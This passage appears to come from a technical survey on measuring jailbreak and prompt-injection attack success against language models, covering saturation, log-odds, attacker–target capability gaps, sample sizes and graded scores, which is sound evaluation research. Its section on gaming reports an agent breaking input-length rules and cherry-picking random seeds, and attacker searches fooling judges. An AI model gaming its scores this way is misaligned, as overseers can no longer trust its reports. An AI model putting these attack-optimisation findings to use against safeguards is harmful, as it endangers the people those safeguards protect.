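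$$S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. The same formula can rank targets if attack sets replace models. If each older set has 200 prompts, the index is 0.82 on GPT-5.2, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as high, and 0.001 on GPT-4.1, which they would class as very low.

The exact values depend on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues base it on the square root of the number of questions to stop very large tests from dominating, so 200 prompts count as about 14. If all 200 are counted, the index for GPT-5.2 falls to 0.06, but GPT-4.1 is still far less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues also found that changing the calculation moved most tests to another category but largely preserved their order.

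### Averages over different targets

Averaging over several targets avoids relying on one model, but the choice of targets can decide which method wins. On the five of the eleven models that played no part in developing either AutoRISE set, the moderate-target set leads 40.0% to 35.7%. Gautam and colleagues also single out the three of these from outside OpenAI's GPT family (Grok 4, Kimi-K2.5 and Phi-4-mini), where it trails 36.3% to 42.2%.

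The second comparison is meant to test how well the attacks carry over to other model families, but Grok 4 does not come from a new family for the moderate-target set, because Grok 3 was one of that set's development targets. On Kimi-K2.5 and Phi-4-mini, the only models from families that neither run used, the moderate-target set leads again, 44.0% to 41.0%.

Most of the moderate-target set's lead over five models comes from its 44.5-point advantage on GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of one of its development targets. Without that model, the moderate-target set averages 28.0% and the frontier-target set averages 33.8%. Each average is correct for the targets it covers, but neither comparison establishes which set is better in general.

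Rankings of methods change between targets in other experiments too. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, as scored by a language-model judge, genetic search and repeated rewriting tied at 64% on Vicuna 7B and at zero on Llama 2 7B. On Qwen3-8B, genetic search scored 46% and rewriting 4%. The tie on Llama 2 is a floor effect, but the tie on Vicuna is not, because either method could have scored much higher or lower. Two methods can therefore tie on a target with mid-range scores even if they differ on other targets.

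Saturated targets also shrink the average gap between methods. The moderate-target set leads the best older set, JBDistill-Bench, by an average of 17 points across the five models that neither run used. On GPT-5.2 the gap is only 1.8 points, and without that model the average lead rises to 20.8. Adding five more models with a 1.8-point gap would reduce the average lead to 9.4 without any change in the prompts. Two papers can therefore report quite different gains for the same method because one included more models that refuse nearly everything or comply with nearly everything.

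Dilution by saturated targets shrinks the measured gain more than it weakens statistical significance. A saturated target adds almost no difference to the average, but its scores hardly vary, so it also adds little noise. Significance suffers mainly because saturated targets use up attempts. If half of a fixed number of attempts go to them, the other targets get half as many attempts as they could have had, and the standard errors on those targets grow by about 40%.

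### Percentage points and log-odds

Percentage points also make gains on saturated targets look small. On GPT-4.1, the moderate-target set beat the best older set 87.0% to 39.6%, a gain of 47.4 points. On GPT-5.4, the frontier-target set beat the best older set 12.2% to 1.4%, a gain of 10.8 points, which looks less than a quarter as large.

The odds of success give a different picture. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

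$$\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. On GPT-4.1, the log-odds rose from −0.42 to 1.90, a gain of 2.32. On GPT-5.4 they rose from −4.25 to −1.97, a gain of 2.28. Both sets multiplied the odds of success by about ten. (Each was tested on a model used in its own development, so both gains may partly reflect a close fit to that model.)

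The percentage-point gain from a tenfold increase in the odds of success depends on the starting rate. From 1%, the success rate rises to 9.2%. From 25%, it rises to 77%, a gain of 52 points, which is about the largest gain a tenfold increase in the odds can produce. From 90%, it rises to 98.9%, and from 99%, only to 99.9%.

The better scale depends on the question. Percentage points suit a company that wants to know how many extra attacks would get through. In 10,000 attempts, a gain of 47.4 points means 4,740 more successes, and a gain of 10.8 points means 1,080. Log-odds are usually fairer for comparing the strength of methods across targets because they are not compressed near 0% and 100%.

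The two scales can even disagree about where a method has its biggest advantage. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco compared TAP's tree search with a one-shot persuasion method on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests per method:

| Target | Tree search | Persuasion | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
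| Opus 4.8 | 667 (8.5%) | 235 (3.0%) | 5.5 | 1.10 |
| Fable 5 | 393 (5.0%) | 33 (0.4%) | 4.6 | 2.52 |
| Fable 5.1 | 685 (8.8%) | 597 (7.6%) | 1.1 | 0.15 |

Tree search's lead over persuasion is largest on Opus 4.8 when measured in percentage points. In log-odds, the lead is more than twice as large on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, because persuasion almost never worked on Fable 5. The two methods are close on Fable 5.1 on either scale. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the change.

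Log-odds are undefined at a success rate of zero, so the five older sets that scored zero on GPT-5.2 can't be placed on the scale without a correction. Log-odds are also noisy at very low rates. The JBDistill-Bench scores rise in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests a set of 500 prompts, so 1.4% would mean seven successes. Allowing for chance in both scores, the gain on GPT-5.4 could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.1, a wider range than the roughly 1.9 to 2.8 for GPT-4.1.

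A method's advantage still varies across targets when measured in log-odds. The moderate-target set beats JBDistill-Bench by 2.75 on DeepSeek-V3.2, roughly ties with it on Kimi-K2.5 and loses by 1.34 on o4-mini. Changing the scale cannot remove this variation, because it reflects real differences in how well the attacks work on each model. The scale does affect the average, however. Over the five models that neither run used, the two AutoRISE sets have mean log-odds of −0.68 and −0.72, so the moderate-target set's 4.3-point lead almost disappears.

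### The capability gap between attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of how success depends on the target, found an S-shaped curve. The researchers tested more than 600 pairings of attackers and targets with four attack methods. The 29 targets ranged from small open-weight models to frontier systems of the time, such as OpenAI's o3. The researchers first removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that they would not refuse to act as attackers. They ran each pairing on 50 HarmBench behaviours, with up to 25 attempts per behaviour, and kept the success rate of the best method.

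They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The capability gap $\delta$ is the attacker's score minus the target's, with both in log-odds:

$$\delta=\mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(t)$$

For each target, they fitted a straight line to the log-odds of success:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=k\delta+b$$

A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages. The curve is flat where the target is much stronger than the attacker, steep in the middle, and flat again where the attacker is much stronger. Across targets, the median slope $k$ was 1.73 and the median intercept $b$ was −0.79. With these values, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of behaviours. An attacker with a score of 50% against a target with a score of 88% has a gap of about −2 and succeeds on 1.4%.

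The steepness of the curve at any point is $k\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate there. This contains the same $p(1-p)$ as the variance of a success-or-failure score, so the curve is steepest at 50% and nearly flat at the ends. The next table applies the median curve to an old method and to an improved one that adds 1 to the log-odds of success on every target:

| Capability gap | Old method | Improved method | Gain (points) |
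|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| −2 | 1.4% | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| −1 | 7.4% | 17.9% | 10.5 |
| 0 | 31.2% | 55.2% | 24.0 |
| 1 | 71.9% | 87.4% | 15.5 |
| 2 | 93.5% | 97.5% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 0.8 |

The improvement is the same in every row, but a tester would see a large gain at a gap of 0 and almost none at −3 or 3. The constant shift is a simplification, since Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attacks moved the curve towards more capable targets and also made it steeper.

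A plateau in published success rates may therefore reflect the target and not the method. Suppose one research group publishes a method, and a year later another group publishes one that adds 1 to the log-odds of success. If the second group tests on a newer target whose MMLU-Pro score is 81% instead of 70%, the median curve gives both methods about the same success rate. The published figures would then show no progress. Running the old method on the new target would reveal the improvement, because the old method would succeed less often there than the new one.

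A plateau within a single search is harder to interpret. When the AutoRISE agent could change only numerical settings, its plateau on GPT-4.1 came from the method, since an agent with full editing rights did far better on the same model. On the frontier targets, new kinds of attack got past a stall at 1% to 2% that had looked like the targets' limit. The starting techniques had worked well on easier models, so the stall came from the combination of those techniques and those targets. A tester can't distinguish these cases from a flat line of scores, and needs to try a different method on the same target or the same method on an easier one.

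Four early Llama models are exceptions to the curve. They resisted attacks far better than their capability would suggest, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of some fits. They suspect the cause was unusually heavy safety training, which MMLU-Pro does not measure. They also warn that a weak model trained specifically to attack could do better than the curve predicts. Success rates at the bottom of the curve are coarse, because with 50 behaviours a single success counts as 2%.

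Newer models are not always harder targets either. In Franco's results, persuasion succeeded on 0.4% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.6% against its successor, although the newer attacker model may explain part of the rise. The fitted curve did predict success rates well for the closed reasoning models of 2025, which Panfilov and colleagues had excluded from the fit. It is unclear how well it predicts them for the models of late 2026.

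### How much of the variation comes from the target

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the target's influence another way, by splitting the variation in success rates among its sources. Its targets were 75 AI agents, made by combining five language models with 15 programs that let a model use tools. A single search method attacked all of them by altering the files, tools and stored memory they encountered during long tasks. The choice of model accounted for 73.6% of the variance in success rates, the choice of program for 25.2%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 1.2%.

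These shares depend on the chosen pool of targets and can change completely with a different pool. The search succeeded about 59% of the time on agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 and between 88% and 95% on the other four models. Without Opus 4.8, the same calculation on the published scores attributes only about 13% to the model and 84% to the agent software. Most of that 84% comes from one program, Aider, which also completed fewer ordinary tasks than any other program. Chen and colleagues advise taking this into account when reading Aider's low attack scores.

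The other four models look alike partly because many of their scores are close to the ceiling. Of the 75 targets, 23 have success rates above 97%. Eleven of the 15 agents have success rates between 97.8% and 99.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the same 11 range from 58.5% to 65.4% with Opus 4.8. Rankings of the agents by vulnerability agree only moderately across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.65, and near-ties at the ceiling probably lower that figure.

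The choice of target mattered less in a study whose targets were more closely matched. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used one attacker and one method, PAIR, and varied the instructions given to the attacker. They fitted a statistical model to 20,812 attacks on five open-weight models. The variance in the log-odds of success was 0.074 between targets and 0.046 between the three kinds of harm named in the instructions. A typical change of target multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change of harm by about 1.24. Both estimates are rough because the study had only five targets and three kinds of harm.

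Feffer and colleagues point out that the size of these effects in percentage points depends on the starting success rate. Their attacks succeeded about 17% of the time overall, and multiplying the odds by 1.31 raises that rate to about 21%. The same multiplier would raise a 1% rate to only 1.3%, a change few experiments could detect.

Neither study compared attack methods, so neither split of the variance includes a share for the method. The AutoRISE scores allow a split that does. Across all ten prompt sets and eleven models, the prompt set accounts for about 48% of the variance, the target for 25%, and particular combinations of set and target for 27%. The set's share is large partly because the ten sets include lists of plain requests as well as optimised attacks. With only the two AutoRISE sets included, the target accounts for about 72%, the set for 5% and the combination for 24%.

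The last of these shares matters most for comparing methods. If it were zero, one set would lead by the same margin on every target, and any target would give the same ranking. Here it is about five times the share for the set itself, so the winner depends mainly on which models the tester picks.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

Small gaps near the floor also require many attempts. For two methods with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number of independent attempts per method is

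$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Success rates | Gap (points) | Attempts per method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.1 | about 23,500 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 0.5 | about 4,670 |
| 1% and 2% | 1 | about 2,300 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 | about 200 |
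| 40% and 50% | 10 | about 385 |
| 80% and 90% | 10 | about 200 |
| 98% and 99% | 1 | about 2,300 |

Telling a 1% success rate from 2% takes about six times as many attempts as telling 40% from 50%, even though the better method in the first pair succeeds twice as often. A ten-point gap is easier to detect between 10% and 20% than between 40% and 50%, because scores vary less away from the middle. But gaps near the ends are rarely that large. Going from 40% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. Multiplying the odds by the same amount from 1% gives only 1.5%, and detecting that difference takes about 8,000 attempts per method instead of 385.

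Existing prompt sets are far too small to detect small differences between low harm rates. Kaur calculated that detecting a fall in a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts. The chance of detecting that fall is about 23% with AdvBench's 520 prompts and about 19% with a 400-prompt version of HarmBench. The same calculation applies to comparing two methods on one model. On GPT-5.2, the moderate-target set scored 3.0% with 200 prompts and JBDistill-Bench scored 1.2%. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 1,000 prompts per set.

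Even Franco's 7,826 attempts per method were barely enough to detect the study's smallest gap. If the true success rates on Fable 5.1 are 8.8% and 7.6%, an experiment of that size would detect the difference about 73% of the time.

Much smaller tests can be adequate when the gaps between methods are wide. *GuidedBench* (2025) uses 200 cases, on the grounds that success rates of different jailbreak methods usually differ by more than ten points. When its results were repeatedly resampled, the 95% confidence interval for a method's success rate was 6.2 points wide on average, and the paper estimates a chance above 90% of detecting such differences. For simple success-or-failure scores, however, 200 cases give an interval that narrow only when the success rate is near 5% or 95%. At 50% the interval is about 14 points wide, and a comparison of two methods with success rates of 40% and 50% would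 have only about a 52% chance of showing a significant difference. Graded scores and request-by-request comparisons can be more precise.

All these numbers assume independent attempts. Prompts that share a template and runs of an adaptive search, such as the three in ACEA, violate that assumption, so real comparisons usually need more attempts.

Extra attempts also cannot make up for having few targets. On the five models that neither AutoRISE run used, the moderate-target set's lead over the frontier-target set ranges from −23.5 to 44.5 points. If those five are a sample of the models a tester cares about, the average lead of 4.3 points has a standard error of about 13 points. Sending each model a thousand more prompts would hardly reduce the standard error, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from differences between models.

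## Scores finer than success or failure

Two attempts with the same verdict can differ. One failed attack may get a flat refusal, while another gets half an answer before the target stops. One successful method may need a single query, while another needs nine. A search that scores these differences can choose between attempts even when every verdict is the same. But the finer score may measure something other than success, and the search would then improve on that instead.

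### Severity of the worst reply

EvoFlint, the evolutionary search over conversation plans, gives each plan two scores. Qiao and colleagues run a plan three times, in conversations of up to ten turns, and a judge rates every reply on a five-point scale, which they convert to a range from 0 to 1. The first score is the share of conversations that end in a violation. The second is the highest severity in any turn $t$ of any conversation $j$:

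$$f_{\text{peak}}=\max_{j,\,t}\ \text{severity}_{j,t}$$

One plan outranks another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Suppose two plans fail in all three conversations. The target refuses the first plan every time, so that plan scores 0 and 0. The target gives a partial answer to the second plan once, so that plan might score 0 and 0.5, which ranks it higher and makes it more likely to survive. Lowering the judge's threshold would also reward the partial answer, but would count it as much as a full one.

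EvoFlint averaged a 72.1% success rate over four targets, compared with 44.0% for X-Teaming, the strongest of the six other methods. The gap was widest on GPT-5.4, where EvoFlint scored 59.7% and X-Teaming 17.4%. X-Teaming finished only 155 of the 159 requests on that target, but the missing four could have raised its score to 19.5% at most. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, X-Teaming scored 20.2% but finished only 94 requests. Its score on all 159 could have been anywhere from 12% to 53%, a range that includes EvoFlint's 35.8%.

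These results don't show how much the severity score helped, because Qiao and colleagues did not run a version that selects on success alone. They attribute the lead mainly to reusing plans across requests. On chemical and biological requests to Claude, where a near-miss signal should matter most, EvoFlint had a success rate of 0% after five generations. Either there were few near misses to build on, or building on them did not produce a success.

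A maximum is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge overrates one reply in fifty, three ten-turn conversations have a 45% chance of containing at least one overrated reply. EvoFlint ends a conversation after three refusals in a row, so a plan that keeps the target talking produces more replies that could be overrated than a plan the target refuses from the start.

There is better evidence that failed replies differ in how much harmful content they contain. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a library of reusable attacks and counted only the judge's top rating as a success. One attack succeeded on 3.0% of 67 requests to the open-weight model GLM 5.2, which looks like a floor. But the judge rated 57 of the 67 replies 3 or 4 out of 5, and the failed replies averaged 0.737 on a separate harm scale from 0 to 1, so the success rate missed a good deal of harmful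 content.

Graded rewards need some care in reinforcement learning because the usual advantage formula can erase differences in their size. If eleven attempts in a group of twelve earn nothing and one earns any positive reward, that attempt gets an advantage of $\sqrt{11}$, or 3.32, whether it was a slight near miss or a complete success. The search in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* adds 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing, so a reward of 0.3 gives an advantage of 1.50 and a reward of 1 gives 2.44. The search can also grade progress by stages, so that an attack that gets past an input filter but is refused by the model can earn more than one that the filter blocked.

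### Loss on a chosen reply

Testers with access to a model's weights can use a score that varies even when the model never complies. They choose a text that they want the model to produce, $t_1$ to $t_T$, and calculate how probable the model makes it after the attack $x$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(t_i\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

and a lower loss means a more probable text. If a change to the attack raises the probability of the whole text from one in a billion to one in a million, the loss falls from 20.7 to 13.8. A tester who sampled a thousand replies before and after the change would almost certainly see no successes either time.

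*Claudini* (2026) describes a search that selects on this loss. Coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote attack algorithms, and the program scored each version by its average loss on a few training cases. In two runs the agent worked against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It had one harmful request to practise on, and the researchers then measured success on 40 others. The first three methods in the table are earlier published ones:

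| Method | Loss on practice request | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Agent, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |

Loss on the practice request ranks the methods almost backwards. Its rank correlation with success is 0.8, but a useful loss should have a negative correlation. Loss on new requests ranks all five methods correctly. Five is a small sample, and the researchers picked the agent's version with the highest success rate from each run, which makes the results in those two rows look better. Still, overfitting to a single request would produce this pattern.

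A second experiment is stronger evidence that guiding a search by loss can produce successful attacks. Agents developed algorithms for making small models output random text, without using harmful requests. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning.

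But the version with the lowest loss did worse than that 82%. Its agent, GPT-5.5, had started the search from an input that already contained the desired text. This shortcut also worked on new random texts, giving a loss of 0.04. Another version from the same agent had a loss of 2.10 and succeeded 92% of the time on the injection task. Testing on unseen cases therefore reveals overfitting to particular examples, but it may not reveal a trick that works on the whole practice task.

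Loss depends on the target model as much as success rate does. One of the agent's best algorithms averaged a loss of 0.27 on Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 4.04 for the best untuned published method. On Llama 2 7B it averaged 4.49, worse than the 3.41 of the best published one. Loss also doesn't measure whether an attack gets past a filter outside the model, and testers can't get the probabilities needed to calculate it from most closed models.

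### Queries to first success

Severity and loss are mainly useful near the floor, but testers can measure effort near the ceiling. Wen and colleagues allowed ten queries per request and recorded how many each method used before its first success, counting a failed request as ten. They compared a random ordering of the attacks in their library with one that favoured attacks the judge had rated highly on average in the same category of harm, with a bonus for rarely tried attacks.

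On Llama 3.3 70B, the random order succeeded on 98.0% of 520 AdvBench requests and the learned order on 99.0%, a difference of about five requests. The random order averaged 2.84 queries and the learned order 1.25. Wen and colleagues calculated the figures for the random order by replaying recorded results. The learned order carries its memory from one request to the next, so its average would probably be higher on a short list of requests.

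The measure has a ceiling of its own, since no method can use fewer than one query. It also loses its resolution near the floor. With a success rate $s$, a budget of $B$ queries and an average of $\bar q$ queries on the successful requests, the overall average is

$$\bar Q=s\,\bar q+(1-s)B$$

On GPT-5.4, the learned order succeeded on 13.9% of the AdvBench requests. That success rate limited its average to between 8.75 and 10, however quickly the successes came, and the actual average was 9.12. The averages for all the methods tested on that model were between 8.45 and 9.67.

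Averaging queries over successes alone separates the methods again, but it is biased because a method that gives up on every hard request will look fast. By the formula, the learned order needed about 3.7 queries per success on GPT-5.4 and PAIR about 4.7. PAIR looks slower, yet it succeeded on 29.4% of the requests, more than twice as many as the learned order.

A success-by-budget curve avoids the choice by plotting ASR@*k* for every *k* up to the limit. The average query count is a summary of this curve, namely the area above it:

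$$\bar Q=\sum_{k=0}^{B-1}\big(1-\mathrm{ASR@}k\big),\qquad \mathrm{ASR@}0=0$$

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plots success rate against number of queries for a search that rewrites and combines 47 existing attacks. The search reached 100% within four queries on 50 requests to GPT-5.6-Sol, so only the first part of the curve could distinguish it from another search that also reached 100%.

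Curves can also cross. On 20 requests to Gemini-3.8-Flash, a coding agent without any ready-made attacks succeeded on 20% after one query and 25% after ten. With the 47 original attacks, it succeeded on 10% after one query and 50% after ten. These gaps are only two requests and five requests, so the crossing could be chance. With the improved attacks added, the agent did best at both points, succeeding on 45% and 75%.

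If nothing succeeds, every curve is flat at zero and effort measures are no help.

### How many different failures

Two methods with equal success rates may expose different numbers of weaknesses. EvoFlint's archive for GPT-4o held 39 plans after five generations, with between four and ten in each of six categories of harm. Scores by category also show where a target is saturated. EvoFlint's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 35.8%, but it was 91% on requests about computer intrusion, 9% on requests about other illegal activity and zero on requests about chemical and biological harm.

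Any count of distinct failures depends on how "distinct" is defined. Ma and colleagues report that their search found an average of 2.6 distinct successful attacks per request within ten queries. They count attack programs, many of which are revisions or combinations of others in the library, so two of them may exploit the same weakness.

A large set of successful attacks can consist mostly of repeats, which matters when developers train a model on it. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two attackers trained by reinforcement learning against the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B. PISmith, the algorithm that Yin and colleagues used, had a success rate of 68.75%, and RL-Hammer had 33.39%. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. He, Wang and colleagues then trained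 the model separately on each set to resist the attacks, and tested both resulting models against three new attacks. The strongest new attack succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on PISmith's larger set and 27.5% of the time against the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

The test was small. The two rates are 19 and 11 out of 40 tasks, and a gap that size would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two models were equally robust. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which simple attacks already beat the untrained model. But Zorz notes that the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

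He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Once an attacker finds one way to override the user's instructions, it earns high rewards by reusing that method. Both attackers had safeguards against this, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could pass its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

One way to correct for repetition is to sort the successes by strategy and calculate an effective number of strategies, as ecologists do for species. If strategy $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the successes, the effective number is

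$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Ten equally common strategies give a score of 10. If one strategy accounts for 90% of the attacks found and nine others share the rest equally, the score is about 1.2, whether the search found a hundred attacks or seven thousand. Sorting the attacks by strategy is the hard part, because a classifier that relies on wording will count rephrasings as new strategies.

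He and colleagues' system, PIPETTE, breaks successful attacks down into reusable components and gives the attacker extra reward for a success that the known components cannot explain. Models trained with it did much better. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks, across three models. But PIPETTE also trains the defending model differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra reward alone.

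### A composite score with no successes

A search can also add breadth to success in a single number. AutoRISE scores each version of its attack program by

$$S=0.60\,r+0.10\,d+0.10\,n+0.10\,c_{\text{cat}}+0.10\,c_{\text{target}}$$

The main term, $r$, is the success rate. Gautam and colleagues define diversity $d$ as the average dissimilarity between pairs of prompt embeddings. Novelty $n$ is the share of prompts that are not close to any prompt from the previous three rounds. The coverage terms are the share of harm categories with at least three successes and the share of targets with at least one.

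If no attempt succeeds, $r$ and both coverage terms are zero, and the score reduces to

$$S=0.10\,(d+n)$$

Suppose one program has a diversity of 0.40 and a novelty of 0.50, for a score of 0.09. An edit that raises these to 0.45 and 0.90 brings the score to 0.135. The search keeps the edit even though none of the prompts has worked and the new ones may be further from working than the old ones, so at the floor it selects for unusual failures.

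The first success changes the score noticeably. With 40 attempts and two targets, it adds 0.015 through the success rate and 0.05 through target coverage. A second success on the same target adds only 0.015, which a 15-point fall in novelty would cancel. Such a fall is quite possible, because an agent that has found a prompt that works will naturally write more like it.

Rewarding unusual failures may help when the known techniques have stalled, because trying different ones may be the only way to get a first success. AutoRISE's run on frontier targets eventually found two new kinds of attack. However, its agent also read detailed results for each technique, so the score was not its only guide. Gautam and colleagues did not try other weights, so it is unclear whether the novelty term helped or wasted attempts.

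The breadth terms narrowed the gap between good and bad searches. On GPT-4.1, the average success rate in the later rounds rose from 46% when the search could change only numerical settings to 79% when it had full editing rights, but the composite score rose only from 0.56 to 0.72. Subtracting the success term leaves about 0.28 for the settings-only search and 0.25 for the one with full editing rights.

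He and colleagues reward breadth only among successful attacks, to avoid rewarding unusual failures. Their breadth reward therefore provides no signal at the floor, where no attacks succeed, whereas AutoRISE's composite score still varies.

### Forecasting rates too low to observe

An attack that fails in every trial may still have a small chance of success, and testers can sometimes estimate how that chance grows over many more prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability, $p$, as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is one specific text, $p = e^{-\mathcal L}$, where $\mathcal L$ is the summed loss defined above, so they can calculate $p$ without waiting for a success.

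They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme-value theory suggests that, among the best prompts, the logarithm of the share scoring above $\psi$ should fall roughly in a straight line, $a\psi+b$. Setting that share to $1/n$ gives the score to expect from the best of $n$ prompts:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so the expected best score rises with $n$. Suppose the fitted line gives the best of 100 prompts a probability of one in a million and the best of 1,000 a probability of one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then shrinks $-\ln p$ by a third, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the best of 10,000 and 1.7% for the best of 100,000. Ordinary testing of the first 1,000 prompts would probably have shown only refusals.

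To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecast how strong the strongest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000, on two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some very large misses brought the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk, the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line.

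Such forecasts could help in choosing between attackers when a search is at the floor. Two attackers with no successes in 1,000 prompts may have quite different forecasts for 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts help divide computing power between attacker models more efficiently.

Like the Good–Turing estimate, the forecast assumes that the source of prompts doesn't change, so for an adaptive search it describes only the current attacker. Because the line relies on ten prompts, it is also sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test set. Without access to token probabilities, testers would have to estimate $p$ by sampling, and they would need about a million replies to see a one-in-a-million output once. Even with access, the probability of one fixed text may be a poor guide to whether the model would give useful instructions in other words.

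### Gaming the finer score

All of these scores can improve while real success does not. In one of the *Claudini* runs, the agent stopped finding genuine improvements after about 95 versions. It then began using longer inputs than the rules allowed, trying random seeds until one did well, and starting each run from the previous best answer. The practice loss fell sharply, but success on new requests did not rise with it.

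A search can also find an easier way to earn a reward than the one intended. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes a search that tests safeguards for financial services. In one task, the attacker has to get a particular piece of personal data past a detector, and its reward rises as the detector's confidence falls. The attacker could evade the detector perfectly by leaving the data out. The program therefore gives no reward unless it finds the data in the attack, but a strict text match can reject data that is disguised but still readable.

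The researchers compared several checkers on 800 of the attacker's prompts. An older language-model checker accepted 13.5% of the prompts with missing data. The best checker, a model called Jev that returns decisions instead of text, accepted 2.5% of those and wrongly rejected 3.0% of the valid prompts.

Judges can also credit an attacker for the wrong failure. The researchers looked for cases in which the main judge, Opus 4.8, had declared a success but cited a bad behaviour other than the one the attacker was seeking. One researcher read 274 such cases and confirmed that the attacker had missed its goal in all of them. Jev rejected 223 of them, or 81%. Part of that is due to Jev's general strictness, since it also rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had credited in ordinary cases.

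A smaller classifier trained on Opus's verdicts agreed with Opus on 92.3% of new cases. That agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because a perfect copy of Opus would repeat all 274 mistakes. The 274 cases also don't show how common such mistakes are, because the researchers deliberately searched for them. The researchers didn't test whether a better judge changes what the attacker learns.

Near the floor, even a low rate of false credit would badly mislead the search. Suppose one attack in a thousand works and the judge wrongly credits 1% of the failures. In a thousand attempts, the search would be credited with about ten false successes and one real one, so it would mostly learn to fool the judge. If a second judge rejected 81% of the false successes and a third of the real ones, the share of credited successes that were real would rise from about 9% to 26%.

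## Choosing and sequencing targets

Finer scores help only if the attempts differ in ways the judge can measure. Such scores also give a search a new measure to exploit. A tester can also keep the same scoring and change the target.

### Difficulty and ability on one scale

Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, puts the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions on a single scale. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, carries the theory over to red-teaming. The target takes the test, each attack is a question, and resisting the attack is the correct answer. If the target has robustness $\theta$ and the attack has strength $\beta$, the chance that the target resists is

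$$P(\text{resist})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-\beta)}}$$

where $a$ is the attack's discrimination, or how sharply it separates robust targets from weak ones. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, $a$ is 1 for every attack. The attack's success probability $p$ then satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta-\theta$$

An attack succeeds half the time when its strength equals the target's robustness, 73% of the time when its strength is 1 unit higher, and 99.3% of the time when it is 5 units higher.

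Fisher information measures how precisely one attempt locates $\beta$ when $\theta$ is known. Score the attempt $y=1$ for a success and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood is $y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $\beta$ works out as $y-p$. The information is the average square of that derivative:

$$I(\beta)=\mathrm{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big]=p(1-p)$$

The variance of a success-or-failure score is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at a success rate of $p=0.5$. After $n$ attempts, the standard error of the estimated strength is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. A hundred attempts give a standard error of 0.2 at a 50% success rate but about 1.0 at a 1% success rate, where reaching 0.2 would take roughly 2,500 attempts.

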